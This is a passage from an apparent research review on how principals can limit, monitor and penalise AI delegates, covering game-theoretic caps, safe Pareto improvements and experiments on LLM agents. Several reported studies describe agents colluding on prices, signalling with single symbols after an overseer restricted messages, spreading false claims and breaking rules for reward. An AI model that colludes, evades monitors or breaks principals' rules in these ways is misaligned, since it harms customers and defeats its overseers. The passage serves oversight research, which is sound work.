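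If more capable models are more biased, testing gains the principal nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a model with capability c has a bias of b(c) = 0.4c − 0.1. A model with capability 1 has a bias of 0.3, and the principal would like to cap it at 0.7. A model with capability 0.75 has a bias of 0.2. The ideal cap for that bias is 0.8, but the model can't go above 0.75, so the principal would let it go that far. The stronger model would therefore pretend to be the weaker one to get the higher cap. The principal can do no better than set the same cap for all models. If capability is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, the formula gives a common cap of about 0.75.

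Bias may also be highest at middling capability. In that case, the principal should set a single cap for the middling models and loosen it for the strongest models, which can prove that they are strong and therefore less biased.

The case for relying on tests therefore depends on how bias changes with capability, which the model assumes is known. A developer that wrongly expected more capable AI systems to be less biased would set the loosest caps on the systems that most needed tight ones.

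#### Limiting how many decisions an AI can affect

Besides capping how extreme each decision can be, a principal can limit how many decisions an AI influences. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a hospital that decides whom to treat on the advice of an AI. The AI either shares the hospital's goal or wants to do as much harm as possible, and the hospital doesn't know which. The hospital gets 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. It knows what share of patients need treatment and rejects any report that contradicts this.

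Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the AI sees an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital's average payoff per patient is 0.4. In the worst case, a hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment but two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate the hospital knows. The hospital treats the larger group, in which nobody needs treatment, and its payoff is −0.6. Without the AI, the hospital would have treated nobody and got 0.

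The hospital can reduce this danger by showing the AI only an attribute that singles out a small group. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. To get the large group treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of it needs treatment, which contradicts the known overall rate of 25%. So at most 1% of patients can be treated unnecessarily. The possible benefit is equally small, and both the harm and the benefit grow at a constant rate as the hospital lets the AI influence more patients.

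This protection is weaker when about half of patients need treatment, because the AI can then plausibly recommend treating either the 1% or the 99%. The model also makes the hostile AI as harmful as possible, so the model is most useful to a principal worried about the worst case. If the AI is merely biased, the hospital may give up useful advice to prevent harm the AI would never cause.

### Limits that change what other delegates do

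With several delegates, even a perfectly faithful one may need a limit. Suppose a buyer's delegate and a supplier's delegate arrange a single order. The supplier's delegate chooses whether to make a custom part or a standard one, without knowing what the buyer's delegate will do. The buyer's delegate can pay the agreed price or reopen the price at delivery. The table shows the buyer's payoff first:

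| | Supplier makes a custom part | Supplier makes a standard part |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reopens the price** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Buyer pays the agreed price** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |

The buyer earns 1 more by reopening the price, whichever part the supplier makes. The supplier's delegate can work this out, so it makes the standard part, which earns the supplier 1 instead of 0. The buyer also earns 1.

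Now suppose the buyer has its payment software release the agreed price automatically on delivery, so its delegate can't reopen the price. The supplier gets 3 from the custom part and 2 from the standard one, so its delegate makes the custom part. Both firms then get 3, which means the buyer gains by taking away its own delegate's best action.

The buyer gains only because the supplier's delegate knows about the limit and responds to it. If the buyer kept the limit secret, the supplier's delegate would still make the standard part, and the buyer would get 0.

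In the prisoner's dilemma between the two firms that share a computing pool, neither firm can gain by limiting only its own delegate, because defection remains the best choice for the other firm's delegate. Both firms have to give up defection to get a payoff of 2 each. Each can safely limit its own delegate by making that limit depend on the other firm's, for example through a contract that caps both accounts or neither.

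*Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies players who take turns giving up actions. When one player gives up an action, the other may find it worthwhile to give one up in return, so the players can reach outcomes that neither could bring about with a single commitment. But in the prisoner's dilemma, taking turns doesn't help if players can only give up whole actions, because a player who has given up defection has nothing left to offer the other for doing the same.

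### Laws for a whole population

When many delegates share an environment, a designer can restrict all of them at once. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). A social law, such as a traffic rule for robots that share a floor, forbids certain actions in certain situations. The designer sets it before the agents start. The law is useful if every agent can obey it and still reach its goals, whatever the other agents do within the law.

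As with the cap on stock orders, the designer needs enough restrictions to keep the robots from colliding, but not so many that they can't get where they need to go. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Some restricted versions of the problem are much easier.

Social laws suit miscoordination problems. A law requiring everyone to pull over to the right would have helped the drivers in Hammond and colleagues' emergency-vehicle experiment, and no driver would have gained by breaking it. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that agents obey the law, which is reasonable if one designer programs them all. In a social dilemma between separate principals, an unenforced law is only an instruction, which a selfish delegate will ignore.

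### Improvements that are safe however the delegates play

The buyer could be confident about its limit because each version of the game had only one sensible outcome. Many games have several. In Chicken, for example, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, but both do very badly if neither gives way. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) ask how a principal should choose which game its agents play if it can't predict how they will play any of them. If the choice is between Chicken and a game that pays each agent $5, the principal has to guess how Chicken would turn out. But sometimes it can compare two games without guessing.

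Suppose two firms' delegates dispute the rights to a brand name. Each can insist or yield, and each can bring in lawyers or leave them out. If both bring lawyers, a clash becomes a costly lawsuit, and a side that yields to one that insists pays both sides' fees. The table shows the payoffs when the delegates make the same choice about lawyers:

| | Both bring lawyers | Neither brings lawyers |
|---|---|---|
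| Both insist | −4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| First insists, second yields | 4, 0 | 4, 2 |
| First yields, second insists | 0, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Both yield | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

If only one side brings lawyers, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, whether the delegates insist or yield. Bringing lawyers is always better for each delegate, so both will do it. They then face a game of Chicken, in which it is hard to predict who will yield.

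If each firm expects to win 4, they can't agree on a settlement, because they can share at most 6. But they can still agree to ban lawyers. The ban halves each payoff and then adds 2. This halves the differences between payoffs, so the delegates have no reason to insist more or less often than before. If they make the same choices as before, neither firm loses from the ban. Both firms gain if both delegates insist or both yield. If only one insists, its firm still gets 4 and the other firm gets 2 instead of 0.

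Such a ban is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no player worse off, and can leave someone better off, however the players would have played the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call a commitment not to take certain actions disarmament. Their proofs that a disarmament is safe rest on two assumptions about how the delegates play:

- Delegates never take a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
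- If two games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs, delegates play both in the same way.

One can show that a change is safe in two ways, both of which start by repeatedly removing dominated actions from the old and new games. The first is to show that every remaining outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every remaining outcome of the old one. This method works for the buyer's limit and requires only the assumption about dominated actions. The second is to show that the reduced games have the same structure and that each new outcome is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the old game. This method works for the ban on lawyers and requires both assumptions.

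Either assumption can fail with language models. The assumption about dominated actions seems more plausible for newer models, because only the oldest model in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments often cooperated in social dilemmas. The other assumption is harder to satisfy, because a language model reads a description of the situation and not just a payoff table. A delegate might well insist more often if the word "lawsuit" is removed from its prompt, even if the incentives stay the same.

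#### What the players must be able to verify

Disarmament works only if each side can rely on the other's commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld focus on commitments that others can check by watching the game. If a delegate promises not to bring lawyers but brings them anyway, the other firm will notice. A court can then enforce the promise, or the firm that broke it can lose its reputation. These are sanctions, but software guards that check a language-model agent's actions could serve as a hard limit instead.

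*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, the 2022 paper that introduced the idea, relies on instructions. The principals jointly give their delegates goals that differ from the principals' own and lead the delegates to play a better version of the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that each principal would then need to see how the other's delegate makes its decisions. To check a disarmament, a principal needs to see only what the other's delegate does.

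#### How hard they are to find

Safe disarmaments can be hard to find in large games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even if only one of two players gives up actions. Checking a proposed disarmament is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks have the same structure. Researchers believe this problem is easier than the NP-complete ones, but they know of no method that is fast in every case. The difficulty lies in matching the actions of the old game to those of the new one, which is trivial in a game as small as the brand-name dispute.

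Oesterheld and Conitzer show that it can be very hard to work out whether one game is a safe improvement on another if the principal makes arbitrary assumptions about how the games' outcomes correspond. But for a class that includes most natural assumptions, a few simple rules of inference are enough to find every safe improvement that follows from a given list of them. One rule is that if game 1 corresponds to game 2 and game 2 to game 3, then game 1 corresponds to game 3.

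### How often safe improvements exist

Besides giving up actions, players can create a safe improvement by settling the game through a token game, in which they announce choices that have no effect of their own but determine what the players must then do. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player could also concede completely, which would give the first player 8 and the second 0, but it has no reason to do so.

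The players could share the 8 if the first paid the second to concede. But if each expects to get 5 by daring, they won't agree on how to divide it. Instead, each can write down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices at the same time. If only one wrote "dare", the second player concedes, and a payment leaves the one who wrote "dare" with 5 and the other with 3. If both wrote "swerve", each gets 4. If both wrote "dare", a lottery between daring and swerving gives each an average of −2. Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players should write down whatever they would have done in the original game, and neither ends up worse off than in that game.

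To find out how often such methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player had between three and nine actions. They then checked whether each method offered a safe improvement:

| Method | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Give the delegates different goals | 6.4% |
| Agree on a single outcome or lottery | 7.5% |
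| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game in which players may also destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| Give the delegates different goals and allow payments | 12.1% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

Payments made by far the biggest difference. They also increased the average amount that token games added to the players' total payoff, from 0.046 to 0.151. But in 71% of the games where a token game with payments worked, only one player could gain, and the other just avoided a loss. A player with nothing to gain might demand a share of the other's gain before agreeing.

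Players may also disagree about which safe improvement to choose. When players gave their delegates different goals, both preferred the same improvement in nearly all the games where one existed. Token games and payments create the most opportunities for safe improvement, but they also leave more to bargain over, because the players had different favourites in most of the games where both could gain.

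The experiment didn't test disarmament, but its results limit how often safe disarmaments can exist. If every outcome left after a disarmament is at least as good as every old one, the players could instead agree on one of those outcomes, which was an improvement in 7.5% of games. If the disarmament leaves a better game with the same structure, the principals could also reach that game by changing their delegates' goals, which worked in 6.4% of games. Together, these cases mean that safe disarmaments can exist in at most about 14% of these random games.

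The percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often firms could use them, because real situations have more structure than random payoff tables. For example, if sellers in a market keep facing the same hold-up problem as the buyer and supplier, the market could use the same limit for every order.

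## Changing what delegates can say and see

Principals can change the outcome of a game without removing any actions by changing what delegates can tell each other and what they can observe. A communication channel can help delegates agree on a plan or check each other's work, but it can also help sellers agree on a high price. Principals may therefore need to open a channel in some games and close one in others.

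### When a message is worth believing

Economists call messages cheap talk if they bind nobody and sending them doesn't change anyone's payoffs. Cheap talk therefore works only by changing what players expect of each other.

Suppose firms A and B could move their jobs to a faster scheduler that works only if both delegates convert their files. If both convert, each firm earns 3. A delegate that keeps the old format earns its firm 2 whatever the other does, and one that converts alone earns its firm 0. Both converting is a Nash equilibrium, and so is neither converting. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Converting is worthwhile only if the other delegate is more than two-thirds likely to convert too, so cautious delegates may never do it.

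If A's delegate announces that it will convert, B's delegate has good reason to believe it, because a delegate that meant to keep the old format would earn 2 either way and gain nothing by lying. In the prisoner's dilemma over the computing pool, a promise to cooperate gives the other delegate no reason to believe it. A delegate that plans to defect would make the same promise as an honest one, since it earns 3 instead of 1 if the other trusts it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) similarly summarise the theory as saying that cheap talk can be informative when interests are sufficiently aligned, but that there are also equilibria in which the messages mean nothing.

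Messages help language models cooperate in a stag hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play the game with and without a channel that let each player send a single word. The channel raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% when all four models were different, and from 52.2% to 100% when each group consisted of two pairs from the same model families.

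The same researchers also tested messages in a ten-round game in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish each other. When the fund multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128. Players who announced that they would contribute became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the fund multiplied contributions by 4, messages raised the rate from 55% to 100% and the payoff from 458 to 480. If four players split the fund equally, as is usual in such games, a multiplier of 4 returns every contributed token in full to its contributor. This removes the conflict of interest, so the result fits the theory.

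Madmoun and Lahlou compared the channel with a form of instruction. After each of several practice games, another model wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the players' prompts. The full course of lessons cut payoffs in the punishment game by 27%, because early games that rewarded defection had led the players to expect betrayal. Replacing the lessons with bland advice raised payoffs above those of untrained players. The researchers recommend simple communication for coordination problems, and their stag hunt results support this. But in the punishment game with the lower multiplier, the channel reduced payoffs about as much as the lessons did.

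Messages can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Lorè and colleagues had four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play four two-player games for ten rounds. One-sentence messages before each round raised the rate of mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. But without messages, two of the models had switched actions in over 90% of rounds, even in a game where cooperating was best whatever the partner did. Part of the gain probably came from steadying this erratic play, and a more capable model might not need that help.

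### Channels between sellers

Sellers can use a communication channel to coordinate at their customers' expense. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) predicts that announcements in its simulated market can, in theory, support collusion only if demand is scarce, because the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma only in that case. The paper also describes a planned test of the case without a dilemma, since language models may collude even when they have no theoretical reason to.

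Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested letting sellers message each other. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint of $90 as the competitive price. In most conditions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt didn't suggest using these messages to fix prices.

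| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 |
| Messages | $90.52 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | $96.26 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 |

Sellers who could send messages asked for higher and more similar prices, and their written reasoning showed more intent to coordinate. The effect on trade prices was less certain because, with ten sessions per condition, the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The sellers who could send messages also earned less in total, which suggests they lost some trades by asking too much.

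The overseer was another model that read the sellers' messages. The researchers warned the sellers that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, the researchers limited every seller's messages to five characters for the rest of the session. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow. Prices still fell to about the same level as when sellers had no channel. The researchers used the warning, the overseer and the message limit together, so the experiment can't show how much the limit contributed.

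The package failed when the sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them unless they kept healthy profit margins. Each seller may simply have refused to lower its price, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest, which takes no coordination. Restricting a channel can't prevent harm that the delegates' instructions would cause even if the channel were closed.

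### Private channels within a team

A private channel can also let some members of a team work against the rest. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents with a common goal divide up work such as software tasks. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described neutrally, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised a judge model's collusion score by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5, but it didn't reliably improve the pair's results relative to their teammates'. The pair did gain an advantage with GPT-4.1 Mini, which the researchers picked for a longer test because it had shown a large effect. The judge may have counted some ordinary teamwork as collusion. In one of the paper's examples, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid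 picking the same one. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested two remedies that add information instead of closing the channel. In the first test, they told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, while a monitor read the private messages and posted any deals to the public board. The pair's advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. In the second test, some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable all week. When the researchers showed every agent a reliable record of the colleague's calendar, the number who believed the claim fell from 8 of 40 to none, although the false messages continued.

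### Hiding prices

Sellers can coordinate without messages if they can watch each other's prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) scored prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Agents that saw their rival's prices and a full history of the market scored about 1. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the history with a summary roughly halved the score, and doing both lowered it further. Changing the format in which agents stated their prices made little difference by itself. Each result comes from five runs, which varied widely.

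Hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. In another market, the two sellers offered identical products and the cheaper one got all the customers. Competition would have brought the price to about 0.13 or less, but when both agents saw each other's prices, it settled at about 0.36, the highest price permitted. When Bichler and colleagues hid one agent's prices from the other, the agent without the information noticed that it could still sell at high prices, and the market price averaged 0.26. These were single runs, but they show how an agent can infer from its own sales what it is no longer shown. A platform may also be unable to hide prices from rival sellers, since customers need to see them.

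### Showing the number of a cap

Delegates may respond to information about a rule even when the rule stays the same. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) tested this in the resource-commons experiment of POLIS, a research programme on rules for multi-agent systems. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each saw how much capacity all four tasks needed and how much the tasks were worth, then made one request. If the requests totalled more than 100 units, the system scaled them down in proportion.

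In two conditions, the system capped every request at 30. The agents saw this number in one condition but not in the other. The table shows how often agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30:

| Agent's goal | Number hidden | Number shown | Number shown, with a request to ask only for what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own principal's payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
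| Everyone's total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

Some agents treated the ceiling as a target. The effect was small, and one sentence of instruction removed it, but it means that publishing a limit is a separate design choice from setting one. Whoever runs a shared pool could enforce a cap without including the number in every prompt, or include it with a reminder that it is not an entitlement. The first option has a drawback that a one-round experiment doesn't capture, because a delegate that doesn't know the limit can't plan around it.

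The experiment also suggests that cooperative instructions can reduce efficiency. Without a cap, GPT-4.1 Mini used the pool at 99.7% efficiency when it pursued its own principal's payoff, but at only 82.5% when it pursued total welfare. Some agents reasoned that serving everyone justified asking for more than their own task needed, and when several did this at once, they distorted the allocation. Under the welfare goal, a hidden cap raised efficiency to 95.8% and a visible cap raised it to 90.3%. Abdullah X found this pattern after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for further testing.

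### A channel too narrow for its rule

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies a channel that carries too little, unlike the one in the market experiments, which caused trouble by carrying too much. The paper builds on a game from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), which studied how agents come to break a rule together. Cahyono reports that this happened in 94% of the earlier study's runs across ten models. In some runs the agents openly agreed to break the rule, and in others one agent privately relaxed it.

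In Cahyono's version, two agents called Alice and Bob each check whether a piece of code has a bug. Each then sends two messages of up to 200 characters each to the other agent and decides whether to accept or reject its work. The rule allows an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, a record of everything it did. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and even the shortest is five times as long as two full-length messages. So the agents can follow the rule only by rejecting everything.

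The reward encourages the opposite. Each agent earns 10 points for judging the other's work correctly and 10 more when its own work is judged correctly. Since the work is usually right, accepting it usually earns points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. This is collusion in the sense that the agents break the principals' rules together, even if the accepted work is sound.

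Cahyono let pairs of agents play until there had been two episodes in which both accepted, and saved 15 such histories each for GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Cahyono then resumed each of the 45 histories many times, changing one thing at a time, for 1,325 runs including controls. Since every remedy started from the same histories, differences in how the collusion had formed can't explain differences in the remedies' results.

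The table shows the share of episodes in which both agents accepted after each change:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and a notice tells the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
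| Fresh agent replaces one of the two, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Fresh agent replaces one of the two, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both lose their memory, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both lose their memory, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. But most pairs kept colluding even after a notice that nobody would pay them any more.

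The penalty was weaker than it looks, because an agent that correctly accepted good work earned 10 points for its verdict and then lost 10, leaving it no worse off than if it had wrongly rejected the work. The audit message also explained that the agent had broken the rule by accepting without the full log. This greatly reduced collusion in GPT-6-Luna but had much less effect on the other two models.

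Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped brought joint acceptance to zero, but only because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion returned sooner than it formed between two new agents. Using a different model for the newcomer didn't prevent collusion, which returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs.

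Wiping both memories worked only if the reward had also stopped. Partial wipes were unreliable. After the reward stopped, deleting only past messages ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% in Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek.

### Lifting the message limit

Finally, Cahyono lifted the character limit and told the agents that they could now send complete logs. Accepting good work no longer broke the rule, so joint acceptance no longer indicated collusion. Cahyono instead planted faults in Bob's work and counted how often Alice accepted it. Among agents with a history of collusion, those running GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, and those running Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. Agents without memory never accepted faulty work.

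Cahyono concludes that removing the cause ended the collusion immediately. The test does show that the agents used full logs properly despite their history of accepting summaries. But its results can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table, and the main experiment has no matching count of planted faults accepted under the old limit. In a small side test with the limit in place, Bob gave a wrong answer and admitted it might be wrong, and colluding GPT-6-Luna agents accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases. They may have been fairly careful about visibly doubtful work all along. The experiment therefore supports lifting the limit mainly because doing so let the agents approve good work without breaking the rule, and less because it made them better at catching bad work.

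Closing the channel completely also stopped most of the rule-breaking. In another side test with GPT-6-Luna, colluding agents that received no messages accepted in only 4 of 60 verdicts. But they rejected nearly everything, including good work, so their checking was useless to the principal.

### When the task can't be done as instructed

The agents in Cahyono's game could not both follow the rule and do well on the measure that rewarded them. The sellers in the auction could, because they could trade at a profit without coordinating their prices. A principal that finds delegates breaking a rule together can therefore start by checking whether any available action would have followed the rule and still earned the reward. If there is none, the delegates will face the same conflict after being punished, and so will any replacements. If there is one, a wider channel may only make it easier for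 them to collude.

The other behaviour of the colluding GPT-6-Luna agents suggests that they had worked around one unworkable rule rather than become generally dishonest. When an auditor asked whether the full log had arrived, they never falsely said yes, although an honest answer lost their partner 10 points. When Cahyono required them to quote only the last line of their test results, which fits into a message, they did so in 55 of 60 cases and never accepted work without it. These tests covered only ten histories of one model.

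Such a workaround may persist more in some tasks than in others. In a pilot where five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, the notice that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, and the audit message cut it to 1 of 20. Cahyono didn't test a wider channel in that pilot.

A principal can make an unworkable rule workable by letting delegates share more information or by requiring less evidence. Cahyono also tried allowing verdicts based on summaries, and agents that had mostly rejected each other's work began accepting it almost at once. This change permits what the rule had forbidden, so it solves the problem only if a summary is enough to judge the work. Requiring the last line of the test results is more specific, but an agent could make that line up. If the platform sent the log straight from its own records, as Nakamura and colleagues did with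 the calendar, the agent whose work is under review could not alter it.

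## Monitoring and penalties

In the two-firm game, a penalty of 2 units for every overdraft was enough to keep selfish delegates to their half of the pool. But this assumed that the pool's owner caught every overdraft. The penalty has to be larger if the owner misses some overdrafts, and larger still if the owner also sometimes punishes honest firms.

### The deterrence condition

Let g be a firm's gain when its delegate breaks a rule, p the probability that the owner catches and punishes the offence, and s the sanction. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

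p × s ≥ g.

A firm earns 1 more by overdrawing than by keeping to its half, whatever the other delegate does, so the gain g is 1. If the owner catches a quarter of overdrafts, the sanction must be at least 4. The original charge of 2 is enough only if the owner catches at least half. When the expected sanction, p × s, equals g, the firm earns the same whether or not it overdraws. Cahyono's colluding agents were in this position when a 10-point penalty cancelled the 10 points they earned by accepting good work.

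In their economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) base the fine on the harm instead of the gain, dividing the harm by the probability of detection. An overdraft costs the other firm 2, so with detection at 25% the fine would be 8, and a firm that overdraws would pay 2 on average. It would still overdraw for an urgent job that earned it an extra 3, which would leave the two firms together 1 better off. A fine of 8 therefore deters only the overdrafts that earn the firm less than they cost the other firm.

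Because only the product of p and s matters, the owner could also check very rarely and charge a huge fine. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 for the highest possible fine, since it saves on monitoring. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to set a lower fine. An offender can't pay more than it owns, and people who dislike risk suffer from the small chance of a ruinous fine. And if every offence carries the maximum fine, a delegate faces the same fine for taking 1% too much as for taking the whole pool, so it has no reason to hold back.

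### Punishing honest delegates

Suppose the owner's monitoring also leads it to punish honest delegates with probability q. Honesty then has an expected cost of q × s, so what deters a delegate is only the difference between the two risks:

(p − q) × s ≥ g.

With p at 25% and q at 5%, the sanction must be 5 instead of 4, and honesty costs 0.25 on average. The table shows how quickly this gets worse if p stays at 25%:

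| Chance of punishing an honest delegate | Smallest sanction that deters | Average cost of honesty | Each firm's payoff if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 6.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 12.5% | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At 12.5%, the firms do no better than with no rule, when both delegates defect and each firm gets 1. Above that, enforcement still produces cooperation but leaves the firms worse off. The fines go to the pool's owner, who could return the money as lower rent, but a firm deciding whether to join the pool will count its expected fines as a cost. As Polinsky and Shavell note, mistaken punishment discourages people from taking up useful activities and can make those who do too careful. A delegate might leave part of its own half unused to avoid a false accusation.

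### Whether a delegate reacts to a fine

The deterrence condition assumes that delegates respond to payoffs, expect enforcement and can pay. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve language models reacted to being told about fines. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and the cheapest with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some prompts added a fine of $2,400 with an unlikely audit, $4,800 with a possible audit or $7,200 with a likely one.

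When the prompt said the law required certified suppliers but mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the smallest fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, although five models still complied every time. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% with the largest fine.

The deterrence condition predicts that a model will break the rule when the fine is small, because a certain saving of $2,400 outweighs an unlikely fine of the same amount. But it doesn't explain why a small fine works worse than none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Another explanation is that the prompt with the small fine also said that an audit was unlikely. A model told only that the law required certified suppliers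 may have assumed stricter enforcement. The experiment changed the fine and the audit risk together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Expectations of enforcement mattered. With milder wording of the regulation and the smallest fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time and Gemini 12%. When the researchers added news that another company had been fined, the rates rose to 92% and 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant in only two models.

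A deadline had the opposite effect. With the same mild wording and small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when the user said the purchase was urgent. Okamoto and colleagues treat urgency as a weakness that all the models share, but the deadline also increased the gain from breaking the rule, because the certified suppliers took at least seven days to deliver and the others took two or three. A fine may therefore need to be larger to deter violations when a purchase is urgent.

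The models in this experiment read about enforcement before choosing but never paid a fine, so the results show the effect of announcing penalties, not of imposing them. A delegate that had paid several fines might behave differently if it learned from them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gives some reason to doubt that small models would learn. People contribute less to a common fund over the course of a ten-round game. Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters kept their contributions level or raised them, and Teo concludes that they didn't revise their beliefs about the other players during the game. The study left open whether larger, newer models revise theirs.

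The deterrence condition also requires someone who can pay the fine. A delegate usually has no money, so the fine falls on its principal, who then has a reason to change the delegate's instructions. This works only if the platform can find the principal. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues point out that fines may be impossible in a system where agents can leave and return under a different identity. A platform could require a deposit before a delegate starts work, but a platform that catches a quarter of overdrafts would need a deposit of at least 4 to deter an overdraft that gains 1.

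### Letting delegates report each other

Better detection allows smaller fines, and some violations may be easy to detect. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, the models' explanations mentioned the regulation in 96% of the violations, so a reviewer who read the explanations would have found most of the violations. But a large platform has a great many actions to review, so it may ask delegates to watch each other.

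Delegates may have too little reason to enforce the rules themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses a game in which players can spend 1 token to take 3 from someone who contributes too little. Everyone benefits if free riders stop, but each player would prefer that somebody else paid to punish them, which creates a second social dilemma. To solve it, Alechina and colleagues propose rewarding agents for monitoring, funded by fees for using the system rather than by fines, which would bring in nothing if nobody broke the rules.

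If reporting is free and gets rid of a competitor, delegates have too much reason to do it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem in three simulated environments:

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents wrote posts to advertise products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites.
- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer.
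- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents caught fish from a lake whose stock regrew unless they took too much.

Each environment came with written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims in advertisements. The simulations ran for up to 15 rounds. In every round, agents could report one another, and any agent the platform removed earned nothing from then on.

Half of the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents through training in some runs and through prompts in others. For training, they used bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments on copies of a Qwen3 model, and trained the matching good agents on good advice and secure code. The mildest prompt for bad agents told them to win at all costs, and the most explicit told them to use reports to eliminate competitors.

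### How false reports defeated the simple mechanism

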